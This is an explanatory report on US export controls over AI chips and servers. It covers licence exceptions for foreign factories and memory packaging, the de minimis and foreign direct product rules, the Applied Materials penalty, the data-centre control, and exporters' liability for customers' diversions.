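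Manufacturers also sometimes ship equipment with functions switched off and sell a software key that turns them on. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amended the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to give such a key the same control status as the hardware it unlocks, under the corresponding software entry. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (BIS, 2024) gives the example of hardware classified under 5A992, whose key is classified under 5D992. An exporter therefore cannot avoid the control on a machine by shipping it locked and emailing the key later.

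### How a chip lawfully reaches a foreign factory

BIS requires no destination-based licence for Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, where much of the world's server assembly takes place. Since November 2026, a factory in Malaysia has needed either a licence or one of the exceptions in BIS's regulations.

A licence exception is a standing permission. An exporter that meets its conditions can ship without applying, but has to be able to show afterwards that it met them. The relevant one for factories is License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, or ACM, which BIS created in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM)* (2025) permits shipments to "private sector end users" for development, production or storage before the goods go on to their final user. The conditions concern four things:

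- **The recipient.** It has to be a private company, in the EAR's sense of one that no foreign government controls. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) adds that it cannot be in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or have its headquarters or ultimate parent there. A Chinese-owned assembler in Penang does not qualify.
- **The goods.** ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* reports that ACM covers every paragraph of 3A090 and 4A090, so a factory can receive bare chips, memory, modules or half-built servers.
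- **The designer.** Days after creating ACM, BIS narrowed it to goods from chip designers that it had approved, because it expected them to classify their chips accurately. Nvidia and AMD are on the approved list.
- **The final customer.** The goods have to be for customers outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, unless BIS has authorised the sale in some other way.

The EAR's definitions of "production" and "use" determine what the assembler may do under License Exception ACM. Production includes manufacture, integration, mounting, inspection, testing and quality assurance, so an assembler can run a new server at full load for two days to find faulty GPUs. ACM does not cover "use", which includes operating the server to train a model for a paying customer. "Use" also includes installation, repair and refurbishing, so on a plain reading, a factory that takes back broken servers needs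 some other basis for holding the GPUs while it repairs them.

Suppose an assembler in Malaysia receives 800 H200 modules under ACM and builds 100 servers. It sells 60 to a bank in Germany, 30 to a Malaysian telephone company and 10 to a buyer in Shanghai. ACM covers the arrival of the modules and the assembly work for the 90 servers sold in Germany and Malaysia. The German shipment is a re-export that needs no licence. The Malaysian sale is an in-country transfer, which has generally needed a licence since November 2026. The Shanghai sale needs a licence that BIS presumes it will deny, and if the Shanghai order existed when the modules arrived, ACM never covered the 80 modules in those servers.

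The exception depends on who the final customer will be, which a factory building for stock cannot know because it has no buyer yet. The exception also leaves the factory's own accounts as the best evidence that 800 modules went out in 100 servers, since an outsider would find it hard to trace a few dozen modules written off as defective. US prosecutions so far have involved false customers rather than leaks of this kind from factories. Such leaks may be rare, or nobody may have looked for them.

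When BIS rescinded the rest of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it kept ACM. According to A&O Shearman, BIS wanted to ensure that advanced items built into foreign-made products stayed within its jurisdiction, a reason that also applies to the worldwide direct product rule. That explains the direct product rule better than it explains ACM, which grants permission and does not create jurisdiction. A more practical reason is that the same rule began to require licences for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where chip companies have packaging and assembly plants. Without an exception, every delivery to those plants would need an application.

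Even so, ACM is narrower in those countries than it was on paper in 2025. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes it as available there "in some circumstances". No exception applies to the new control on data centres that serve Chinese companies unless BIS provides one. An assembler that knows its servers are going to such a data centre therefore cannot rely on ACM for the GPUs in those servers.

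A plant whose ultimate parent is American may not need ACM. BIS's exclusion for US-headquartered recipients also covers their subsidiaries, if the exporter files a report by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties and their parents, the product name and stock number, the TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS could use these reports to compare the GPUs entering a US-owned plant with the servers leaving it.

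Some of this work can lawfully take place in China. A temporary general licence, a blanket permission with an end date, lets some companies headquartered elsewhere have controlled items assembled and tested in restricted countries when the finished products are for customers outside them. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* reports that BIS extended this permission to high-bandwidth memory and that it expires on 31 December 2026. Until then, compliance depends on whether a controlled part leaves China again, so its presence in a Chinese factory is not evidence of a violation.

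### Memory that leaves inside another package

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips. China's chip companies need it for their own accelerators, so it is valuable to smugglers even without a GPU.

BIS did not control HBM separately until 2 December 2024, and gave companies until 31 December to comply. The October 2022 rules covered finished GPUs, including their memory, but for about 26 months a Chinese company could import the memory alone without a licence under 3A090. Any stacks it stockpiled during that time were lawful purchases, whatever chip it later paired them with.

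Under paragraph 3A090.c, BIS controls memory stacks with a memory bandwidth density above 2. This density is the speed at which a stack moves data, in gigabytes a second, divided by its area in square millimetres. An HBM3 stack moves about 819 gigabytes a second and occupies roughly 110 square millimetres, so its density is about 7.4. The memory in an ordinary server has a density well below 1. This leaves little room for a product redesigned to fall just under the limit, like the one Nvidia made when BIS first limited link speeds.

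A memory stack is harder to control once a factory has sealed it into a package with a processor. BIS generally classifies the package by its main function, and 3A090.c does not apply if that function is processing. This makes no difference for an H200, because the GPU is controlled anyway. But a package with a weak processor might fall outside every paragraph of 3A090, even though it contains the same stack that needed a licence before packaging. Anyone who removed the stack from the package would then have a part that the seller could not have shipped to China directly.

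BIS's conditions for License Exception HBM suggest that it had this risk in mind. The exception covers slower stacks, with a density below 3.3, that an exporter sends for packaging in a country where the memory would otherwise need a licence. Under the main conditions, as ArentFox Schiff summarises them, the designer of the finished package must buy the memory directly, and the exporter must ship it directly to the packaging site. The site must then confirm in writing to the memory's producer that it packaged the stacks and sent them to that designer. These conditions remove the distributor from the chain and give the producer a document to compare with its own deliveries.

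But these conditions bind only exporters that need the exception. A producer that sells HBM to a distributor or packager in Taiwan generally needs no licence, so it has no legal duty under the exception to ask for written confirmation. The protection is strongest for packaging in China, where a US official would look first, and weakest where the first sale is lawful. Smugglers of complete servers exploited the same weakness in Malaysia and Thailand. A memory producer could close much of that gap by requiring the same confirmation from every packager as a term of sale.

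### Processor dies that cross the limit in packaging

A die is the piece of silicon that a foundry cuts from a wafer. The designer decides what happens to it next and may send it to a packaging company that has no contract with the foundry. In a January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) described two ways a foundry could unknowingly supply a restricted chip.

A chip designer can order a die that reaches the performance limits in 3A090 and falsely tell the foundry that its performance is lower. In October 2023, BIS tried to help foundries detect this with a red flag, a fact that obliges a seller to inquire further before shipping. The red flag applied to products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS later concluded that a chip with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the limits, so the foundry might see no warning sign. Inspecting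 the design file was not dependable either, because contracts could bar the foundry from analysing it and performance is hard to judge from the file.

In the other case, the die may be as modest as the designer claims, but a packaging company joins it to others, and TPP adds up across the dies in a package. A die with a TPP of 1,500 and an area of 450 square millimetres is below 1,600, the lowest TPP that 3A090.a or 3A090.b covers. Four of them in one package have a TPP of 6,000, well over the 4,800 at which 3A090.a applies whatever the performance density. The density stays at about 3.3 because the area grows as fast as the performance. The foundry could sell the four dies freely, but the packager would need a licence to send the finished chip to China.

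BIS called the risk of misrepresentation "not hypothetical" and said it had observed persistent efforts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. It also cited press reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. This is good evidence that designers and their agents have tried to evade the controls, but much weaker evidence of scale, because BIS was justifying a new rule and gave no number of dies in its explanation. In a related rule the same month, it added 16 parties to the Entity List, 14 under China and two under Singapore.

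Estimates of smuggled chips probably leave out dies obtained this way, because Epoch AI and CNAS based theirs on servers, GPUs and the vendors who sell them. Most counts would include a Chinese company's accelerator as domestic production even if it contained a foreign-made die. If many such dies got through, some of what researchers regard as China's own output is also diverted hardware.

BIS based its presumption about advanced logic chips on two facts that a foundry can check. The foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can ask the packager for the transistor count of the finished package. The foundry therefore no longer had to rely on the designer's claims about the chip's performance.

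### Graphics cards made for games

Whether 3A090 covers a gaming graphics card depends partly on what the maker designed or marketed its chip for. Paragraphs a and b do not apply to a chip that is neither designed nor marketed for data centres, as long as its TPP is under 4,800. A gaming chip at or above that figure is controlled, although a BIS exception lets sellers send some consumer chips to China if they notify BIS first.

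Nvidia's RTX 4090, a card for high-end gaming computers, has a TPP of about 5,300 and came under export controls in late 2023. Nvidia then released a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. Its chip measures roughly 609 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 7.7, above the 5.92 limit for data-centre chips. Nvidia could sell the card in China without a licence because it was sold for gaming computers, but it would have needed one to sell the same chip there as a server product.

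A workshop that moves a gaming GPU to a narrower card with a server-style cooler changes nothing that BIS measures, but it removes the distinction between gaming and server cards on which the exemption rests. The modified card is still a poor substitute for an H200. The RTX 4090 comes with 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H200's 141, and lacks the fast links that let eight GPUs work together. It is more useful for running moderately sized models than for training large ones. Controlling gaming cards below the limit would affect millions of ordinary buyers to deny Chinese companies a second-best product, which is a reasonable argument for leaving the limit where it is.

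### Controlled at export, or sensitive only later

The GPUs in the Tampa and Houston cases needed a licence for China as parts, whether or not the exporter knew what the buyer would build with them. The Houston defendants allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with an invented brand, which hid the GPUs' classification from inspectors but did not change it. HBM shipped to China since December 2024 without a licence or an exception was also controlled as a part. A die whose designer understated its performance was controlled too, although the foundry that made it had been told it was not.

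Some parts can be exported freely when they are sold but become sensitive through someone else's work. Examples are a gaming card below the limit, an HBM stack sold before December 2024, and a modest die that a packager later combines with others. A seller who checks the control list correctly will still approve each of these sales, and would have to learn about the buyer's plans to decide otherwise.

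Dies are the difficult case because a foundry can receive identical-looking orders from a designer who lied about the die and from one who described the die truthfully but didn't disclose how it would be packaged. The first die is controlled when it leaves the foundry, while the second becomes part of a controlled product only at the packaging plant, perhaps in another country and under another company's name. The foundry may be unable to tell which die it has made until it hears from the packager.

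## Does a licence requirement survive reassembly abroad?

A licence requirement on an AI chip still applies after reassembly abroad, however many times the hardware is rebuilt. For most other parts, the answer depends on where the part was made, how much of the finished product's value it accounts for, and where the product is going.

A company sending goods from one foreign country to another works through up to three tests. BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* gives them in this order:

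1. Is the item of US origin? If it is, the item is subject to the EAR and the company can skip the other two tests.
2. If the item is foreign-made, do controlled US parts make up more than a set percentage of its value? This is the de minimis rule.
3. If they don't, is the item the direct product of specified US technology, or of a factory that relies on such technology? This is the foreign direct product rule.

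If every answer is no, the item is outside the EAR. If any answer is yes, BIS has authority over the item, but many such items need no licence. A US-made desk fan in Singapore is subject to the EAR, but its owner can sell it to almost anyone without a licence.

### Goods made in the United States

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists "All U.S. origin items wherever located" as subject to the EAR, with no time limit and no maximum number of resales. A server built in California is still subject to the EAR in a Taiwanese warehouse or on its third owner's premises in Malaysia, even if someone has put it in an unmarked box. The EAR also cover anything physically in the United States, so a Taiwanese server passing through Los Angeles is subject to them while it is there.

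When goods pass through one country on the way to another, BIS treats the shipment as an export to the second country. If the allegations against Earthmade's owner are true, the servers he sent from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur for forwarding to China were exports to China from the start, and it would not matter that shipments to Malaysia needed no licence at the time.

### How much US content a foreign product can contain

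Once a foreign manufacturer has built a US part into its own product, BIS looks at the product as a whole and applies the de minimis rule. A product exactly at the limit is still exempt. The term "de minimis" entered the EAR in a major revision in 1996, according to the Federal Register (2008).

| Limit on controlled US content | When it applies |
|---|---|
| 25% of the product's value | Most destinations, including China and Russia |
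| 10% | Destinations in BIS's country groups E:1 and E:2, such as Iran, North Korea and Cuba |
| Zero | Particular combinations of product and destination |

The zero limit covers, for example, foreign computers above a set speed that contain controlled US-made chips other than memory and are bound for a group of countries that includes China. It also covers US military parts inside products bound for arms-embargoed countries, and some chipmaking machines bound for China that contain a US-made chip. For one type of lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto wafers, BIS drops the zero limit if the country that first exported the machine also controls its export. Japan has controlled these exports since July 2023 and the Netherlands since September 2024.

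Only controlled content counts towards the percentage. BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* defines controlled content as US-origin items that would need a licence, or in most cases a licence exception, to go to the product's final destination. A US-made fan inside a server bound for China does not count. The company must value the controlled parts at fair market value and cannot reduce the percentage by citing the hours its workers spent on assembly.

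The same product can therefore be exempt for one destination but not for another with the same 25% limit. ArentFox Schiff's *De Minimis Calculations* gives the example of an ordinary US-made chip, classified under 3A991, in a Chinese-made device. The chip counts as controlled content if the device is going to Russia, because a very wide range of electronics now needs a licence for export there. It would not count if the device were made in Finland, because BIS has a special rule for countries that cooperate on the Russia sanctions.

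BIS also treats a US part as incorporated in the foreign product only if the part is essential to the product's functioning, customarily included when the product is sold, and shipped with it. A US-made accelerator card packed loose with a server would probably not meet these conditions, so it would remain a US item that needs its own licence.

Each company does this calculation itself, and BIS does not review the result before the goods ship. According to BIS's *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules*, a company can skip the calculation if the finished product would not need a licence for its destination anyway.

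### A part inside a part

Suppose a Malaysian company builds a controlled US sensor into a cooling controller, and a Thai company then builds the controller into a server. The Malaysian company has to count the sensor as US content when it exports the controller. Under what BIS calls the second incorporation principle, the Thai company can leave the sensor out when it calculates the server's US content.

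BIS followed this principle for years before publishing it, according to Pillsbury's *Commerce Department Clarifies Second Incorporation Rule*. It set the principle out in an advisory opinion dated September 2009 and released in January 2010. The law firm DLA Piper (2021) says the principle lets foreign manufacturers disregard US content that others have already incorporated. This is practical, since a manufacturer that buys thousands of finished units could hardly trace every component inside them.

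Mondaq's *BIS Issues Guidance on Second Incorporation Principle Under De Minimis Rule* describes the opinion's limits. The first incorporation must be complete and must have produced a "foreign-made discrete product". The US content of that product still counts until the second incorporation is also complete. The company that requested the opinion had asked about avionics (aircraft electronics) that suppliers outside the United States were selling to a foreign aircraft maker. BIS stated the principle but declined to decide how it applied to that equipment on the limited information it had.

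That leaves room for argument about what counts as a discrete product. There is a good case that a GPU baseboard does, because server makers buy it separately. If the de minimis rule were the only test, a US-made chip on a Taiwanese baseboard might then no longer count in the calculation once a Malaysian plant put the baseboard in a server. Two other rules, covered below, make this argument less useful to smugglers of AI hardware than it looks.

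### Applied Materials and the machines finished in South Korea

The de minimis rule applies only to foreign-made products, so a US company might try to make its own product qualify by finishing it abroad. In February 2026, BIS settled a case involving such an arrangement at Applied Materials, a California company that sells ion implanters. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon wafers to change their electrical properties. The company's plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts, made the main modules and shipped them directly to customers, including China's largest chip foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC).

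According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), Applied Materials' trade compliance group began discussing a "dual-build" process in spring 2020, in case the government restricted customers such as SMIC. On 25 September 2020, BIS wrote to the company that certain shipments to SMIC now needed a licence. The next day, a managing director told staff that they needed to go into "hyper drive" on South Korea. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List that December.

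Under the new process, Gloucester began building the equipment when SMIC placed an order. It then sent the half-built modules to the company's South Korean subsidiary with the other parts needed to finish them. Workers there completed and tested the modules and shipped them to China. Some modules needed no work and stayed in storage in South Korea until the rest were ready.

Applied Materials' compliance group believed that the work done in South Korea made the equipment South Korean. It borrowed a customs-law test, "substantial transformation", which asks whether manufacturing has produced an article with a new name, character or use, and it relied heavily on the number of hours worked there. The company's software blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the block whenever a shipment met the group's checklist. Meanwhile the company was still asking BIS for licences to ship directly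 from Gloucester.

BIS rejected the test because it appears nowhere in the EAR. It considered the equipment to be of US origin throughout, because production had begun in the United States for a named customer and Gloucester had supplied virtually every part. BIS also reasoned that the de minimis rule did not apply, because South Korean workers had combined US parts with other US parts, so there was no foreign-made product for a US part to be incorporated into.

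The order covers 54 shipments between March 2021 and June 2022 and two attempted ones, together worth about $126 million. Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252,500,300, twice the value of the goods and the most the law allows. BIS (2026) called it the agency's second-highest penalty ever. The agency also required two audits of the company's export compliance and suspended a three-year ban on its exports on condition that it pays the penalty and completes the audits. The company said the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their own investigations without action, according to a Reuters report relayed by TrendForce.

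So foreign assembly does not end the licence requirement when one company sends a kit of parts abroad to fill one restricted customer's order. The Applied Materials case gives much less guidance on an ordinary server plant in Malaysia, which might take boards from Taiwan, memory from South Korea, power supplies from China and a few components from the United States. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials, Rejects Customs’ Substantial Transformation Test* criticises BIS for giving no threshold for how much foreign content makes a product foreign. It asks whether the result would have been different if the foreign parts had come directly from other countries, or if Gloucester had not been filling a specific order. It also points out that the same machine could be South Korean for customs purposes and American for export control.

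These are fair complaints. Because Applied Materials settled, no court has reviewed BIS's reading either. But the facts were unusually bad for the company, and its own timeline strongly suggests that the South Korean work was a way to keep selling to SMIC. BIS nevertheless did not accuse the company of evasion, and described the company's legal theory as a misunderstanding.

The finished implanter also needed an outer enclosure and a factory interface, the automated section that handles wafers. Suppliers in Asia made both parts, which were shipped from Singapore to SMIC without entering the United States. BIS accepted that these parts were outside the EAR, even though nobody could safely operate the machine without them. The Gloucester modules remained controlled after they were installed alongside these parts in China, and the enclosure remained uncontrolled.

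### Chips made abroad with US technology

Most AI accelerators do not count as US-made under the first test. A Taiwan-made GPU such as the H200 adds little or nothing to a server's US-origin content, even though its designer is American. With only the first two tests, BIS would have a weak claim over the server's most important part.

The foreign direct product rule gives it that claim. A direct product is the immediate result of using a technology, as a chip is the result of the design software and factory processes used to make it. The rule has several branches for different products and buyers. The advanced-computing branch, in section 734.9(h) of the EAR, applies when a foreign-made item meets two conditions. One concerns how someone made it, and either of these is enough:

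- The item is the direct product of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and on a specified list, which covers much of the know-how for chips, computers and telecommunications.
- The item comes from a plant outside the United States that is itself the direct product of listed US technology, or that has a "major component" which is. A major component means equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

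The other condition is that the item belongs to 3A090, 4A090 or one of the ".z" entries for other machines that contain such chips. Neither condition concerns value. If a foundry uses a single essential US-designed machine, every 3A090 chip from that production line can fall under the EAR.

The branch covers items bound for any destination in the world, and BIS kept that scope when it rescinded the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. The general rule used to be much narrower. *General Prohibition No. 3*, an official summary from 2020, describes the ordinary branch as covering only goods under national security controls that are going to listed countries of concern. A rule tied to listed countries would leave a Taiwan-made chip outside the EAR while it stayed in an unlisted country. Under the worldwide scope, the chip is already subject to the EAR when it arrives in Malaysia, so BIS has authority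 over a later sale to a Chinese company's office there.

A foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to the EAR remains so when built into a foreign-made board, server or other item (National Law Review, 2026). A GPU that enters Malaysia in one server, leaves as a loose module and goes into another chassis therefore needs a licence for China at each stage, regardless of the new chassis, the new owner or the price of the finished machine.

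An assembler may not know how a supplier made a component. BIS publishes a model certificate in which a supplier can confirm that an item would be subject to the EAR under one of the direct product branches. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not consider it a sufficient check on its own.

### One server, two destinations

In a hypothetical example, a plant in Malaysia assembles a $400,000 server containing $80,000 of US-made parts that would need a licence for either China or Iran, so controlled US content is 20% of the server's value. The server has no AI accelerator, it is too slow for the zero limit for fast computers to apply, and no branch of the direct product rule covers it.

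If the plant sells the server to a buyer in China, the limit is 25%, so at 20% the server is outside the EAR. If the buyer is in Iran, the limit is 10%, so the server is subject to the EAR and needs a licence because of the embargo.

Now the plant fits eight Taiwan-made H200s. To isolate their effect, assume that the price and the US content stay the same. The percentage is still 20%, but it no longer decides anything:

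| Server | Destination | US content against the limit | Subject to the EAR? | US licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accelerator | China | 20% against 25% | No | Not needed |
| No accelerator | Iran | 20% against 10% | Yes, under the de minimis rule | Needed |
| Eight H200s | China | 20% against 25% | Yes, under the direct product rule | Needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Eight H200s | Iran | 20% against 10% | Yes, under both rules | Needed |

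Without an accelerator, a small drop in the server's value could change the result. The server is exempt for China only if its value is at least $320,000. If the plant had to value it at $300,000, the US share would be 26.7% and the server would be subject to the EAR.

For Russia, the limit is also 25%, but more parts count towards it. If the server contained another $30,000 of ordinary US-made chips that need a licence for Russia but not for China, the controlled share for Russia would be $110,000, or 27.5%. BIS would then have authority over a sale of the server to Moscow but not to Shanghai.

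Second incorporation could lower the total. If $45,000 of the original $80,000 were inside finished controllers that the plant bought from another foreign company, only the remaining $35,000 would count. That is 8.75% of the server's value, which is below the limit even for Iran. The plant might still be breaking the law if it had a US owner, because the Treasury's separate sanctions rules can prohibit such sales whatever the percentage.

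None of these adjustments affects the server with the H200s, which would still need a licence for China even if a workshop doubled its value with foreign components.

### Data centres and later changes of use

The November 2026 rule goes further for data centres that give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP. Section 744.24 of the EAR, which sets this control, also counts companies from Macau and other arms-embargoed countries. It covers 3A090 and 4A090 items and related ".z" machines, but not high-bandwidth memory shipped by itself.

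BIS removed the de minimis allowance for this control. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision because it applies to a covered US-origin item even after the item is built into a foreign-made product. A re-exporter who knows about the prohibited use cannot rely on the US share of the product being small. The State Department's rules for military goods work similarly, since a US defence article generally remains controlled inside a foreign product.

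The change matters most for accelerators made in the United States. The direct product rule covers foreign-made items, so it does not apply to a chip produced entirely in Arizona. Suppose a foreign company puts a $30,000 accelerator of this kind into a $400,000 system built for some other purpose. Because the chip is 7.5% of the system's value, the company might argue that the system is no longer subject to the EAR under the de minimis rule. That argument now fails if the company knows that the system is going to a data centre above the threshold. It may still work for other uses, unless the system as a whole is a direct product of US technology, as many electronics are.

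BIS had already applied the idea to chipmaking tools. According to EMSNow's *Correcting and Clarifying Export Controls Issued on Advanced Computing*, an exporter needs a licence for a listed component if it knows that a foreign company will build the component into equipment for making certain chipmaking tools in China. The exporter needs the licence even if the foreign equipment is not itself subject to the EAR.

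Because the control also covers later changes of use, a data centre can come under it without buying anything new. Suppose a data centre in Johor lawfully buys 1,000 H200s and rents 400 of them to a Chinese company. That is about 6.3 million TPP, below the threshold. If the company later increases its rental to 800, the total is about 12.6 million TPP, and the data centre needs a licence.

The owner or operator of the data centre, or whoever else makes the transfer, must apply for the licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this is true whether or not that party took part in the original sale, so a company that bought the servers second-hand has the same obligation as the first owner. A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS's approval.

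The Bureau of Industry and Security gave data centres that were already above the threshold 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This is probably the main practical pressure on a foreign operator with no assets in the United States, because it will want to buy the next generation of chips. Detection is harder because a change of tenant produces no customs declaration or shipping record, and the data centre and its customer are the first to know about it.

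If a customer is added to the Entity List after lawfully buying equipment, the supplier may also need an export licence to send the software keys that renew the customer's right to use it. BIS's rule on licence keys does not cover keys that unlock dormant functions, but adding a function can change the equipment's classification.

### What is still outside the rules

A US-made chassis or power supply can go to most buyers in China without a licence, and an equivalent made in Taiwan without listed US technology is not subject to the EAR. A smuggler who already has the GPUs can therefore lawfully obtain the rest of the server, much as SMIC could lawfully receive the enclosure for its ion implanters.

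Foreign-made chips below the limits in 3A090 are outside the advanced-computing branch, even if the foundry used US equipment. Whether another branch covers them depends on the buyer. For certain Entity List companies, such as the Chinese technology group Huawei, BIS's authority covers almost any foreign-made item produced with the listed technology, whatever its performance. For Russia, it covers foreign-made products of US technology that are on the US control list or on special lists of further goods. A modest processor made in Taiwan could be shipped to a shop in Shenzhen without a US licence but need one for Huawei or a dealer in Moscow.

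Advanced chips made entirely without US technology are also outside the EAR, but probably few exist. Applied Materials alone sold SMIC 180 machines between 2016 and 2020, and many were still running when BIS issued its order. Under the text of the rule, an accelerator that SMIC makes on such machines appears to be subject to the EAR if it meets the thresholds in 3A090, even if a Chinese company designed it. BIS has few practical ways to stop that chip from moving between two companies in China.

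Chinese foundries could leave the rule's scope by replacing US machines with machines from other countries. Applied Materials believed that foreign competitors could quickly supply most of what it sold to SMIC. But BIS has extended its authority to some of those competitors' products. Certain foreign-made chipmaking machines bound for China are subject to the EAR if they contain even one chip from a plant that relies on listed US technology, although BIS excludes some shipments from the licence requirement.

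## When is an exporter responsible for what its customers do next?

If an H200 GPU reaches Shenzhen without a licence, the last reseller may be the only one who broke US law, or the company that exported the GPU to a different country months earlier may have broken it too. That exporter can be liable under US law on three grounds, which differ mainly in how much it needs to have known.

| Ground | What the seller did | What the seller had to know | Maximum for each violation |
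|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed export | Shipped an item without the licence it needed, or caused or aided such a shipment | Nothing | $374,474 (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| General Prohibition Ten | Sold, moved, financed or serviced an item connected with a violation | That a violation had occurred, was about to occur or was intended | The same |
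| Crime | Committed a violation wilfully | That the conduct was unlawful | A fine of $1 million and, for a person, 20 years in prison |

Congress set these limits in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The fixed civil limit started at $300,000, and the Commerce Department adjusts it for inflation. For AI hardware, the limit of twice the transaction's value is usually higher. At the alleged Earthmade order's price of about $281,000 a server, the civil maximum for one server is about $562,000. BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which may cost a manufacturer more than a fine.

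One shipment can lead to both a civil and a criminal case. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes parallel investigations in which BIS handles the civil side and the Justice Department takes up evidence of wilful or knowing misconduct.

### Civil liability without fault

Most court authority for civil liability without fault comes from two decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The older case began in August 1985, when Iran Air ordered three signal generators, a type of electronic test instrument, from the German affiliate of the US manufacturer Fluke. The purchase order specified delivery to Frankfurt airport, for forwarding to Tehran. Fluke's German and Dutch companies had none in stock, so they got them from the United States. Invoices within the Fluke group carried a warning that the goods were licensed for Germany, but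 the invoice to Iran Air did not. Iran Air shipped the instruments to Iran without a re-export licence.

The Commerce Department imposed a $100,000 penalty on Iran Air without claiming that the airline knew it was breaking the law. Ginsburg (1993), writing for the court in *Iran Air v. Kugelman*, upheld the department's reading of the statute. Congress had required knowledge or wilfulness for the criminal offences but not for civil penalties, so the department could penalise an unwitting violator. The court sent the case back for a better explanation of the amount.

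Officials apparently never charged any of the Fluke companies, although the German one had a purchase order with Tehran on it. The regulation of the time barred anyone from re-exporting such goods without permission. It also barred exporting them from the United States if the exporter knew that someone would re-export them. The American manufacturer was therefore responsible for its customer's re-exports only if it knew about them in advance.

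The other decision extended liability without fault to companies that aid a violation. BIS accused the courier company FedEx of aiding 53 unlicensed shipments of aircraft parts and equipment to a French company and a Pakistani nuclear institute, both on the Entity List. According to BIS, FedEx's screening software did not flag a recipient unless its name matched the list exactly, even when the address was nearly identical. FedEx settled, then sued to stop BIS from penalising companies that unknowingly aid a violation.

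FedEx lost *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*. Millett (2022) noted that an earlier version of the regulation covered only those who "knowingly" aided a violation. The department later deleted that word, and Congress kept the regulations in force when it passed the 2018 law.

Both decisions are still good law, but they are weaker support than they look. Congress has excluded export controls from ordinary judicial review of agency action, so FedEx had to show that the department had plainly overstepped its powers, a test the court acknowledged is hard to meet. The court held only that the statute did not clearly forbid the department's reading, not that the reading was the best one. The Iran Air decision relied on *Chevron*, which required courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024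 but left earlier decisions based on it in place. Congress's choice in 2018 to keep the regulations is probably stronger support now.

Some of the rules also limit liability without fault. The November 2026 control on data centres that serve Chinese companies requires a licence only if the supplier has knowledge of that use, so a supplier without that knowledge does not violate it.

It is less clear how far "causing" or "aiding" extends. FedEx itself carried the parcels towards the barred recipients, and Iran Air itself took the instruments to Iran, so neither court had to decide whether a company can unknowingly aid a re-export by its customer's customer. Read literally, "aiding" would cover making any product that is later diverted, since the diversion could not happen without the product.

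### What counts as knowledge

In the EAR, knowledge includes certainty about a fact and awareness of a high probability that it is true or will become true. BIS can infer that awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. The same definition applies to phrases such as "reason to know".

General Prohibition Ten depends on this definition. It matters most to a company whose own sale needed no licence, such as a server maker shipping to Malaysia in 2025. If the server maker knew that the buyer would send the servers to China, it broke the law by shipping them. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the prohibition also covers banks that finance such a deal, and that a bank can count as knowing if it goes ahead despite red flags. According to MassPoint, another law firm, the prohibition applies to people and companies of any nationality,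 in any country. A freight company in Penang or a repair shop in Bangkok can therefore violate it too.

BIS has never put a number on "high probability", but a sanctions case gives some idea of how much the government has to prove. Epsilon Electronics, a California company that makes car audio equipment, sold about $3.4 million of this equipment to a distributor in Dubai. According to LexBlog, the Treasury's sanctions office fined Epsilon $4.07 million because the company had reason to know that the goods were meant for Iran. On appeal, the court held that the government did not have to prove that the goods reached Iran, according to Hughes Hubbard's *D.C. Circuit Affirms OFAC’s Broad Enforcement Authority on Exports to Iran* (2017). But the court also found that the office had not properly explained why it imposed the penalty.

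The Treasury's rules are separate from the EAR, but the same reasoning could apply to both. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case have traced only some of the servers to China. In a civil case based on what a seller had reason to know, BIS might not need to trace the rest.

A company can also be treated as knowing something its compliance department doesn't. BIS warns that it can attribute an employee's knowledge to the whole firm. If the Supermicro indictment is accurate, a member of the company's board knew where the servers were going while its compliance staff were putting holds on them. Supermicro can reasonably say it was deceived, but it also booked the sales. BIS says that failing to pass such information to responsible managers may count as self-blinding, its term for a company's efforts not to find out.

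### Red flags and the duty to ask

*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, BIS's "know your customer" guidance, explains what BIS expects of sellers. A seller should look for red flags in the information it already has. If there are none, it can rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to verify it. If there are any, it has to inquire and then decide whether the answers explain them. If they don't, the seller should drop the deal or put the facts before BIS, usually in a licence application. A seller that ships anyway risks BIS treating it as having known what the customer would do.

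A company that follows every step in the guidance can still face civil liability for an unlicensed export, because the guidance states that it "does not change or interpret the EAR". BIS (2004) proposed deleting that statement and creating a safe harbour, a set of steps that would protect a seller from being treated as having known, but the statement is still there.

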